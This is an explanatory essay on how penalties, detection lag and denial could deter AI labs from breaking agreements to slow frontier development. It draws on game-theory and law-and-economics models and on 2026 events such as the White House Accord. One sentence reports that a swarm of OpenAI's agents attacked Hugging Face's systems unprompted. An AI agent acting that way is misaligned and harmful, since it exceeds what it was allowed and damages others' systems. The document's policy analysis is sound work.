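# Penalties for leaving an AI coordination agreement: what could deter a lab from defecting

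## What would an AI coordination agreement be, and what counts as leaving it?

In an AI coordination agreement, AI developers or their governments accept shared limits on how fast the developers build their most capable systems, or shared requirements for the safeguards they must have in place while building them. Writers on the subject call the developers "labs", though the leading ones are large companies, and call the most capable systems of the day "frontier models". In an early attempt in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on technological threats to human survival, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no lab paused. The likely reason, according to Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, is that none could be confident that the others would follow.

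By the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of several labs were asking for a slower pace. They call this "pacing", which means developing capabilities more slowly than a lab could, so that safety work can keep up. A joint promise to do this does little if a lab can drop it as soon as it benefits from doing so. Any failure to keep to the agreement, announced or hidden, counts as defection.

### Why a lab might want a slowdown and still break it

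In this example, two equally strong labs must each choose between slowing down and racing. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both labs slow down, neither falls behind and both have time to make their systems safe, an outcome each values at 3. If both race, they stay level but their systems are less safe, and each gets 1. A lab that races alone takes the lead and the market that goes with it.

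If Lab B slows down, Lab A gets 3 by slowing down too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Signing an agreement does not by itself change the payoffs in the table, so each lab still gains 2 by breaking it while the other keeps it. That incentive changes only if a lab faces consequences for defecting.

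The gaps between real labs are small enough to make the temptation to defect serious. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a few months of undisclosed work could turn a follower into the leader. A leader that holds back may also lose ground. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead.

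The labs' real payoffs may not have this order, though. Suppose an executive believes that a lab racing alone would quite likely lose control of what it builds. The payoff of 5 might then fall to 2, and the lab would prefer to keep the agreement for as long as the others kept it. It would need proof of their restraint far more than a penalty. (Game theorists call this an assurance game.) Anthropic described itself in roughly these terms in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors, which Felstead quotes. The company wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. It also wanted the terms to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its list doesn't cover what happens to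 a lab that restarts early.

Anthropic might not need a penalty, but a lab cannot see its rivals' payoffs, and the rival least worried about the danger has the most to gain from racing. An agreement that works only if every member's payoff from racing is 2 rather than 5 is risky, so it is safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Who makes the agreement, and who could punish a breach

Labs could make the agreement among themselves. According to Felstead, the most developed design comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it and notifies the others, who pause development of similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met predefined safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. In a stricter version,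 each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a still stricter one, the labs sign a formal agreement. The other labs, and perhaps the auditor, could punish a defector by going back to racing, shutting it out of shared work, exposing it in public or, if there is a valid contract, suing. It is doubtful that American antitrust law would let competitors make such a pact, but International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports private talks among the companies about a new safety body.

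Alternatively, one government could set limits for every lab in its jurisdiction. An agency and the courts could then fine or prosecute a lab or block a release, and no lab could escape the limits by withdrawing its signature. But a US law would have little effect on a lab in Hangzhou, and American labs would cite that lab as their reason for not slowing down.

Agreements between states try to close that gap, and only other states can punish a breach. They penalise the government that let its labs run ahead, and that government has to deal with the labs. People who favour a slowdown disagree about how soon such agreements become necessary. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei thinks American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese labs are free to advance. He would start with narrow deals between states, such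 as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later agree a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. On his view, a purely domestic agreement could not provide enough time even if every American lab kept it.

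### Four ways out

The simplest way to leave is open exit, in which the lab announces that it is withdrawing. Everyone knows at once, so the only open question is whether they can and will respond before the lab benefits from no longer being bound by the agreement.

In a covert breach, a lab breaks the limits while claiming to keep them. It gains the time between the start of the defection and its discovery, called the detection lag. Outsiders are badly placed to shorten that lag. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had postponed a training run, Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside the labs, with desks, access badges and company laptops, so that they can check what engineers do.

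A lab can also keep the wording of an agreement but reinterpret what it covers. Anthropic's rules for itself show how easily this might happen. The company says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for research on alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions), safety and security. Anthropic alone decides which research falls into which category, and much of it could fit either, so the boundary could shift even if the company acts in good faith. Reinterpretation is hard to punish because the lab will deny that it has broken the agreement, so someone outside the lab must have the authority to interpret the terms.

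Finally, a lab can move the work to a subsidiary, a partner or a rented data centre in a country outside the agreement. Chip controls offer a close parallel. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Chinese developers rented computing power in overseas data centres, on chips that American rules kept from them, and the US Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule aimed at the practice until 16 November 2026.

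### Punishment, denial and credible threats

Responses to a defector fall into two kinds. Punishment, such as a fine, penalizes the defector afterwards but lets it keep its technical gain. Denial stops the defector from obtaining or using that gain, for instance by cutting off the computing power it needs to finish training.

In the table, a lab gets 5 if it races alone and 3 if it keeps its word, so a fine has to exceed 2 to deter it. If the prize is really 50, the fine has to exceed 47. Denial reduces the prize itself. If the others cut off the lab's computing power halfway through and the unfinished model is worth only 2, the lab would have done better to stay, even without a fine. But denial has to happen before the lab gets the gain. A single measure can both penalize the lab and deny it part of the prize. For example, a regulator that forbids the sale of a finished model takes away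 revenue and keeps the model off the market, though the lab can still use it in its own research unless the ban covers that too.

Either kind deters only if the threat is credible, meaning that the punisher would still want to carry it out, or would be bound to, after the defection. In the table, A's threat to race if B races is clearly credible, because A would then do better by racing too (1 against 0). Carrying out that threat would also end the slowdown that both labs wanted. A government's threat to cripple its own leading lab might preserve the slowdown among the rest, but a government that fears falling behind China may not want to carry it out.

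### What the labs had agreed by December 2026

Amodei (2026) made his main case for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. He hoped that pacing might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to every frontier company, which Anthropic promised to allow whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek terms with authoritarian ones. His outline includes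 no consequence for a company that breaks the limits. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier labs, who can press their companies to act but cannot commit them to an agreement.

The replies were warm and short. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, and neither committed to a slower schedule. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, write that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, planned share offerings and a White House anxious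 about China all discourage them from doing so.

The nearest thing to a signed agreement came on 29 September. President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company undertakes to maintain four "layers of controls and audits":

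- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside;
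- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They said that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps whether or not anyone required them.

The four layers set no limit on speed, so a company could honour all of them and train its next model as fast as its chips allow. The Accord is therefore a coordination agreement only in the weaker sense of a shared promise about safeguards. Even there, each company has wide latitude, because the signatories named no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. They attached no penalty either. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.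 Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies are not publicly known to have signed anything between then and early December that goes further. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and settled some dates, which Reuters lists in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The published milestones include no consequence for missing them.

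Proposals have moved faster than agreements. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to passages that Lifland quotes, the law would let the government block both commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, and would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Such a law would deter mainly by denial. Amodei would also keep ordinary liability for harm, which deters by punishment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough alone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may surpass humans, which would rise as safety methods improve. They did not explain what would happen to a company that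 exceeded it, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill, not yet passed, to add audit and disclosure rules for self-improving AI.

### An exit without a penalty

In February 2026, Anthropic showed how a lab can leave a commitment without a formal penalty. Its public Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will have ready as its models grow more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February, dropped that pledge, which the news site Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead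 over a competitor.

Anthropic abandoned this promise openly. No other lab had joined it, so there was no other party to object. Anthropic had no deposit to lose, but it did risk its reputation. Whether the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act on an abandoned public pledge is a separate legal question.

In the table, a lab that pauses alone gets 0 and its rival gets 5. Anthropic argued in its June essay, in lines Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, and that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If that is right, the old pledge would have hurt the company without protecting anyone.

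Critics answer that a promise with such a condition may never bind. Tech Trenches called the June offer to slow down if rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. The February terms are open to a similar objection, since a company in a close race can nearly always conclude that its lead is too small. This matters more to a potential partner than whether Anthropic is sincere. Rivals saw the company revise its own rule when the rule became a burden, so they have reason to expect it to do the same with a joint rule unless leaving carries a penalty.

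Anthropic did later slow down somewhat on its own. In November it postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. The effect on the race looks slight. Lifland's group estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research at the company continues in the meantime. The group thinks this figure is somewhat too low.

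## How large and how quick must a penalty be to make leaving unprofitable?

In the two-lab example, a fine of just over 2 deters a lab only if the fine is certain, and real punishment is rarely certain. The usual way to account for this comes from the economics of crime. According to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), the condition for someone who cares only about average gains and losses is that the gain is greater than p × f, where f is the fine and p is the probability of having to pay it.

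If half of all defectors escape the fine, it must be at least 4 to offset a gain of 2. If nine in ten escape, it must be at least 20. Delay raises the required fine further. Suppose the lab gains at once, pays the fine three years later and discounts the future at 30 percent a year. The fine must then be about two and a half times as large, so the minimum of 4 rises to nearly 10.

In the simplest version of the theory, a bigger fine can always make up for a smaller chance of detection. Raising fines costs less than hiring investigators, so the enforcer does best to set the fine at everything the offender owns and save on detection. Polinsky and Shavell derive this result and then list reasons to doubt it. For example, juries may hesitate to convict when the sanction is extreme, and offenders may try harder to hide, so the chance of punishment can fall as the fine rises. Becker adds that risk-seeking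 offenders respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its size. People who stake billions on a training run may well be risk-seeking, though nobody has measured this.

Becker was looking for the amount of crime that minimizes society's total loss from crime and enforcement, and that amount usually isn't zero. He writes that if deterrence were the only aim, one could raise p, the probability of conviction, close to 1 and make the punishment exceed the gain. An AI agreement is closer to that case than most laws are, because a single successful defection could restart the race for everyone.

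### What a lab cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more money than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applies this limit to accident law. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Shavell also describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage. The company may build the plant only because other people would bear most of the possible damage.

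A lab's assets limit how much any fine can deter it. If a lab stands to gain 47 by defecting and owns assets worth 30, no fine can deter it, even if detection is certain. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.5, the largest expected fine is 15, so fines cannot deter a lab that stands to gain more than 15. Unless p is close to 1, fines fail at gains well below the value of the lab's assets.

Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that the offender's gain can't be used to pay the fine, but they say this often won't hold. If defection brings in money, a court can take that money too. The lab with a gain of 47 and assets of 30 would then lose both if caught, leaving it 30 worse off, and would keep the 47 if not. Defection would become unprofitable once the chance of losing both passed 61 percent (47 divided by 77). This deterrent is weaker when the gain is a technical lead or what a research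 team has learned, because a court would struggle to seize those, while it can seize revenue and shares.

What triggers the penalty also affects how well it deters a lab with limited assets. Suppose a lab has assets of 30 and its project has a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 100. Precautions costing 4 would cut the chance to 10 percent. If the lab is liable for any harm it causes, precautions reduce its expected payment only from 6 to 3, so it skips them. If it is liable only when it has neglected the precautions, taking them removes the whole expected payment of 6, so it takes them. Shavell proves more generally that when assets are small, a rule that penalises carelessness induces more care than a rule that charges for all harm, because compliance removes the liability completely.

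Penalties for breaking the agreement have an advantage over liability for the disaster that might follow, because a lab can be fined while it is still solvent and before anyone has been hurt. After a catastrophe, the lab might no longer exist, and perhaps no court would be left to order payment.

Insurance does not easily cover the losses a firm cannot pay itself. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that others would otherwise have borne, so has little reason to buy it. Governments can make insurance compulsory or admit only firms with enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements may improve decisions about risk but may also shut out some firms that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when the insurer can observe how careful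 they are, and less careful when it can't. An insurer that cannot see inside a lab would have trouble setting a premium for secret training.

The remaining option is a sanction that doesn't depend on the firm's wealth. Polinsky and Shavell show that an enforcer should first raise fines to the limit, since they are cheaper than prison, and consider prison only if those fines don't deter enough. If the rule is clear and everyone obeys it, the threat of prison costs almost nothing because nobody serves a sentence. For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be personal penalties for executives, or denial, which reduces what a lab gains by leaving.

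### How long a breach can stay hidden

Becker's rule treats the gain from a breach as fixed, but in a race the gain grows until someone notices the breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

The model has two profit-maximising labs, each of which chooses a speed at every moment between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable lab stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, disaster may strike at any time, with hazard rate λ, and would end both labs' profits for good. A lab's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The labs discount future profits at rate r. Pacing means that both labs advance at speed g, in step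 with safety knowledge.

In the version that matters most for penalties, a lab keeps a new model in-house for a period L before releasing it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release, so L is the detection lag. When a lab finds that its rival has broken the agreement, it races from then on. In the cases that depend on this threat, it is credible because racing is also the most profitable reply to a rival that races.

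Proposition 4 in the paper gives the condition under which the labs can sustain pacing. It uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value as the true hazard, which may change.

- **Low hazard.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the labs cannot sustain pacing at any lag. That expression is the extra profit growth the two labs get by racing together instead of pacing together. When it outweighs the danger to their profits, they don't want the agreement in the first place.
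- **Middling hazard.** If the effective hazard is at least that high, and the true hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing can last if and only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, L*.
- **High hazard.** If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last however long the lag is. A lab that raced alone would lose more through danger than it gained through growth, so it needs no threat to keep it in line.

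To find L*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two payoffs, both measured as multiples of the lab's initial profit flow. Pacing forever is worth

P(0) = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Racing against a rival that notices only after L is worth

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

Here s is the time since the defector's first faster model came out, and Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated by then. The first integral covers the period when the defector sells faster models against a rival whose products still reflect the slow pace. The second covers the time after the rival's own faster models arrive. The factor in front of the second integral is the lasting reward for the defector's head start, which is (1 − g)L when the rival begins to race. The rival never catches up because neither lab can go faster than a pace of 1. L* is the lag at which B(L) equals P(0).

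### A worked example

With r = 0.3, α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A constant hazard of 0.15 falls between them, so the outcome depends on the lag. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data on real labs.

Pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5. In the formula for racing, the first integral comes to 10 − 10e^(−0.1L) and the second part to 4e^(−0.1L), so

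B(L) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, B(0) is 4 and defection is unprofitable. Setting B(L) equal to 5 gives e^(−0.1L) = 5/6, so L* = 10 × ln(1.2), or about 1.8 units of time. If a rival takes longer than that to notice the defection, the threat of a renewed race no longer deters it. At that lag, the head start leaves the defector's later profits about 31 percent higher than if both labs had raced from the beginning, and the rival's retaliation cannot undo that gain.

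The only penalty in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the rival's racing. Suppose we extend the model so that somebody also takes a share of the defector's profits from the moment the rival's faster models reach the market. This reduces only the second part of the formula. If the penalty takes half of those profits, the payoff becomes 10 − 8e^(−0.1L), and L* rises to about 4.7. If it takes all of them, the payoff is 10 − 10e^(−0.1L), and L* is about 6.9.

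| Detection lag | Racing, no penalty | Racing, half of later profit taken | Racing, all later profit taken | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.03 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Even total confiscation fails at a lag of 7, because the defector has already earned enough to make leaving profitable before the penalty starts. This result depends heavily on the penalty's timing. The rival can see the breach after L, when the defector releases its faster model, but it needs another L to release its own faster models, and the table assumes that the penalty starts only then.

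Prompt punishment works far better than delayed punishment. At a lag of 10, the defector's payoff without a penalty is 7.8, so taking 36 percent of its profit from the day the breach becomes visible brings the payoff down to 5. Taking 100 percent after a further delay of 10 is not enough. In this example B(L) never reaches 10, so a punisher that takes half of all profits from the day the breach becomes visible makes this defection unprofitable at any lag. A punisher that takes all profits can wait up to 6.9 units after that day and still make it unprofitable.

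These results depend heavily on the inputs. If α is 0.55 instead of 0.5, so that being more capable is slightly more profitable, L* without a penalty falls from 1.8 to about 1.0. If the hazard is 0.20 instead of 0.15, L* rises to about 4.6, nearly as much as the late penalty on half of profits achieved. The labs' own fear of disaster does the same work as a fine, and a lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated needs a much larger penalty than one that doesn't. With a hazard of 0.05, the two labs would get 6.7 each by racing together and only 5 by pacing. A penalty would then have to hold both of them in an agreement that neither wanted. (Society might still want it, since the labs in the model count only their lost profits.)

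The length of a time unit is also unspecified. If it is a year, an L* of 1.8 is about 22 months, which seems generous compared with real release schedules. I put no weight on that figure because the growth and discount rates behind it are invented.

Some of the model's simplifications probably make it too optimistic. It assumes that a hidden AI system brings the lab no benefit until release, whereas a real lab can use one to speed up its own research and widen its lead in secret. Other simplifications make it too pessimistic, such as ignoring the chance that a hidden system causes a disaster before release, which would make secret racing less attractive than the formula implies. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a breach is always discovered after exactly L, which removes the uncertainty in Becker's rule.

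They suggest shortening the lag. Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes, perhaps from METR, which tests frontier models, would let rivals learn about capabilities before release. In the example, cutting the lag from 5 to 1 makes pacing more profitable than defection even without a penalty.

### The prize that keeps labs racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit grows smoothly with capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a contest for commercial leadership and asks how much of the race comes from that contest.

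His model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A larger share brings the end of the period closer but leaves less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the potential gains of all three. Otherwise, the labs divide their ordinary business value and one wins an extra prize, with better odds for labs that reach the end earlier.

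When the labs race, they put 50 percent of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, they put 0.06 percent into research and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

Gan attributes the gap in catastrophe probability to two causes. A racing lab competes for the prize, and it counts only one-third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but removing it after the disregard for others' losses closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives the prize, and every other private benefit of speed, three times its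 proper weight. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the three figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 percent.

Gan calls this calibration illustrative, which seems right. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs are inputs he took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, that computing power doubles every six months and that labs discount the future at 0.25 percent a month. He also set the research share at 50 percent, then chose how strongly the prize rewards early arrival so that the labs would pick that share. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no setting of that reward would make them do so. The 69 months is an output of the model, but it depends on all these assumptions.

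The reasoning behind the results is more reliable than the figures. Suppose only one lab adopts the slow research share. Its rivals reduce their share somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent, but they still want the prize, and their own models still create danger. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is only 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it.

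Gan does not calculate what such a defector would gain, but the gain can be worked out from his formulas. Suppose two labs keep to the common rule and the third secretly raises its research share to about 3 percent. It finishes about 32 months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize rises from one-third to about 85 percent. Even with the extra danger included, its expected payoff rises by roughly 70 percent. To cancel that gain, a penalty would have to take about 42 percent of the defector's expected payoff. This defector does far less research than a racing lab, so an inspector looking only for all-out racing would miss it.

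Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. He concludes that its audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, since a lab that passes every audit still gains as much as before from finishing early. To test the effect of more safety work, he raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. The labs respond by racing harder, putting 75 percent of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability would be 4 percent.

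If the prize depends only half as strongly on arriving early, the labs cut research to 8 percent of computing power and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent, with no extra safety work. A penalty could weaken that dependence by reducing the commercial value of being first, for example by banning the sale of a model built in breach of the agreement.

Audits can still help enforcement. An auditor who measures how fast a lab is moving and tells the other members shortens the detection lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan's argument rules out relying on safety audits alone to change a lab's interest in speed. He leaves detection and response times to a companion paper on restraint between two countries.

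### When sanctions do harm

Han and co-authors have used evolutionary game theory to study AI races since 2019. In their models, strategies that earn more spread through a population because players copy them rather than working out the best strategy in advance. In the baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer either follows safety precautions throughout the race or ignores them, and in each round others may find out about a developer who ignores them.

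The payoffs in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) show why safe development is hard to sustain. Two developers share a market benefit b in each round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed s. If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 3, a safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 0 and the unsafe one gets 3. Two safe developers get 1 each, and two unsafe ones get 2 each. The model also includes a large prize for finishing first and a risk of disaster for those who skip precautions.

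Under these payoffs, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones unless disaster is likely enough. Punishing all unsafe behaviour can therefore lower total welfare. The overview in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this happens in some short races, because punishment suppresses fast work whose benefits exceed its risks. It adds that regulators usually have little data on a technology's risk early in its development, so they can't easily tell whether they are dealing with such a race. Simple rewards for safe behaviour do not fully solve that problem either.

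*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a way to avoid over-regulation that resembles a coordination agreement. Two developers can promise each other to act safely, and they are punished only for breaking that promise. If both think the danger is slight, they can decline to promise and avoid punishment for moving fast when it does no harm. The paper compares punishment in which the punisher gives up 0.3 units of payoff to take 1 from the violator with punishment in which it gives up as much as it takes. A lab that would have to damage its own business to hurt a defector faces a similar choice.

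I doubt that the warning about over-regulation fully applies to the most dangerous systems. The baseline model treats a disaster as a setback for the developer who took the risk. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster ruins everyone, so working fast must bring much larger benefits to justify the risk. The point about uncertainty is stronger, because labs that disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether leaving the agreement should be penalized at all, and a voluntary promise would leave out the labs that think there is little to fear.

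### What false accusations do to the calculation

So far only defectors have paid penalties. In practice an evaluator may misread a training log, or a lab may run an experiment it sincerely believes the agreement allows. Let q be the probability that a lab which keeps the agreement is punished anyway. It then expects to lose q × f by complying and p × f by defecting, so only the difference between the two deters it. The fine has to be at least

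f = gain / (p − q).

If a lab gains 2 by defecting and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, the fine must be at least 4 to deter it, assuming honest labs are never fined by mistake. The minimum rises to 5 if an honest lab has a 10 percent chance of being fined, and to 10 if that chance is 30 percent. If honest labs are as likely to be fined as defectors, no fine deters defection.

Mistakes also make labs less willing to join. In the two-lab example, the agreement is worth 2 to each lab compared with a race. If a compliant lab has a 30 percent chance of being wrongly fined 10, it expects to lose 3, more than the agreement is worth, so it would rather not sign. For any p and q in the example, labs will join and comply only if a defector is at least twice as likely to be punished as an innocent lab. The condition is stricter if labs are risk-averse. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that,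 in law generally, the possibility of mistakes is a reason to keep fines below the maximum.

Paying the fines to the other members would soften this, since each lab would also receive money when its rivals had the bad luck to be fined. But it would give every member a reason to accuse the others.

Small error rates add up when inspections are frequent. Suppose an evaluator checks each of three labs every quarter and wrongly reports a breach 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the 36 checks over three years is 84 percent. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a second look, but not if it makes everyone race forever, which is the threat that sustains pacing in the middling case of Fudenberg and Koh's model. False alarms don't arise there because labs see each other's released models perfectly. In the worked example, false alarms arriving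 at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time would lower the value of pacing from 5 to about 4.7, since an alarm would move both labs to a race worth 4. With less to lose, a lab would be tempted to defect at a shorter lag. Noisy signals of cheating have set off price wars among cartel members in the same way.

An agreement can punish fewer honest labs by demanding stronger evidence, but it will then catch fewer defectors. Suppose a loose standard of proof catches 90 percent of defectors and wrongly punishes 20 percent of honest labs, while a strict one catches 60 percent and wrongly punishes 2 percent. If a lab gains 2 by defecting, the minimum fine that deters it is about 2.9 under the loose standard and 3.4 under the strict one. The expected fine for an honest lab falls from 0.57 to 0.07, so the strict standard looks better in this example. But strict proof usually takes longer to assemble, and in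 the worked example even total confiscation failed to deter defection when the delay was long enough. The members could therefore respond in two stages. On early evidence, they could suspend a training run for a few weeks, which does little harm to an innocent lab and stops a guilty one from extending its lead. They could reserve the large fine for a proven breach.

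## What kept firms inside cartels, and what happened to those that cheated?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to keep prices up, usually by limiting how much they sell. Each member earns more if it secretly sells extra while the others hold back, much as a lab gains by racing while its rivals slow down. Members can rarely sue a cheat, because the law usually forbids the pact. Even where cartels were legal, members generally assumed that no outsider would enforce the contract, as Levenstein and Suslow (2006) note in *What Determines Cartel Success?* Members therefore had to enforce their agreements themselves, which included telling cheating from bad luck.

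Competition law may treat a safety agreement like a price cartel, even though the agreement would hold back development to protect outsiders as well as the labs. The public gains when a cartel collapses, because cartels enrich their members at their customers' expense, but it could lose badly if a safety agreement collapsed.

### Secret price cuts

An announced price cut rarely gains a firm much, because its rivals match it. American sugar refiners in the 1920s often matched cuts within minutes, before customers had placed their orders. A firm that cheats therefore offers a favoured buyer a secret discount. Stigler (1964) built his theory of cartels around such discounts and treated policing the agreement as a problem of information. A firm whose sales fall may not know whether a rival is cheating or customers happened to buy less.

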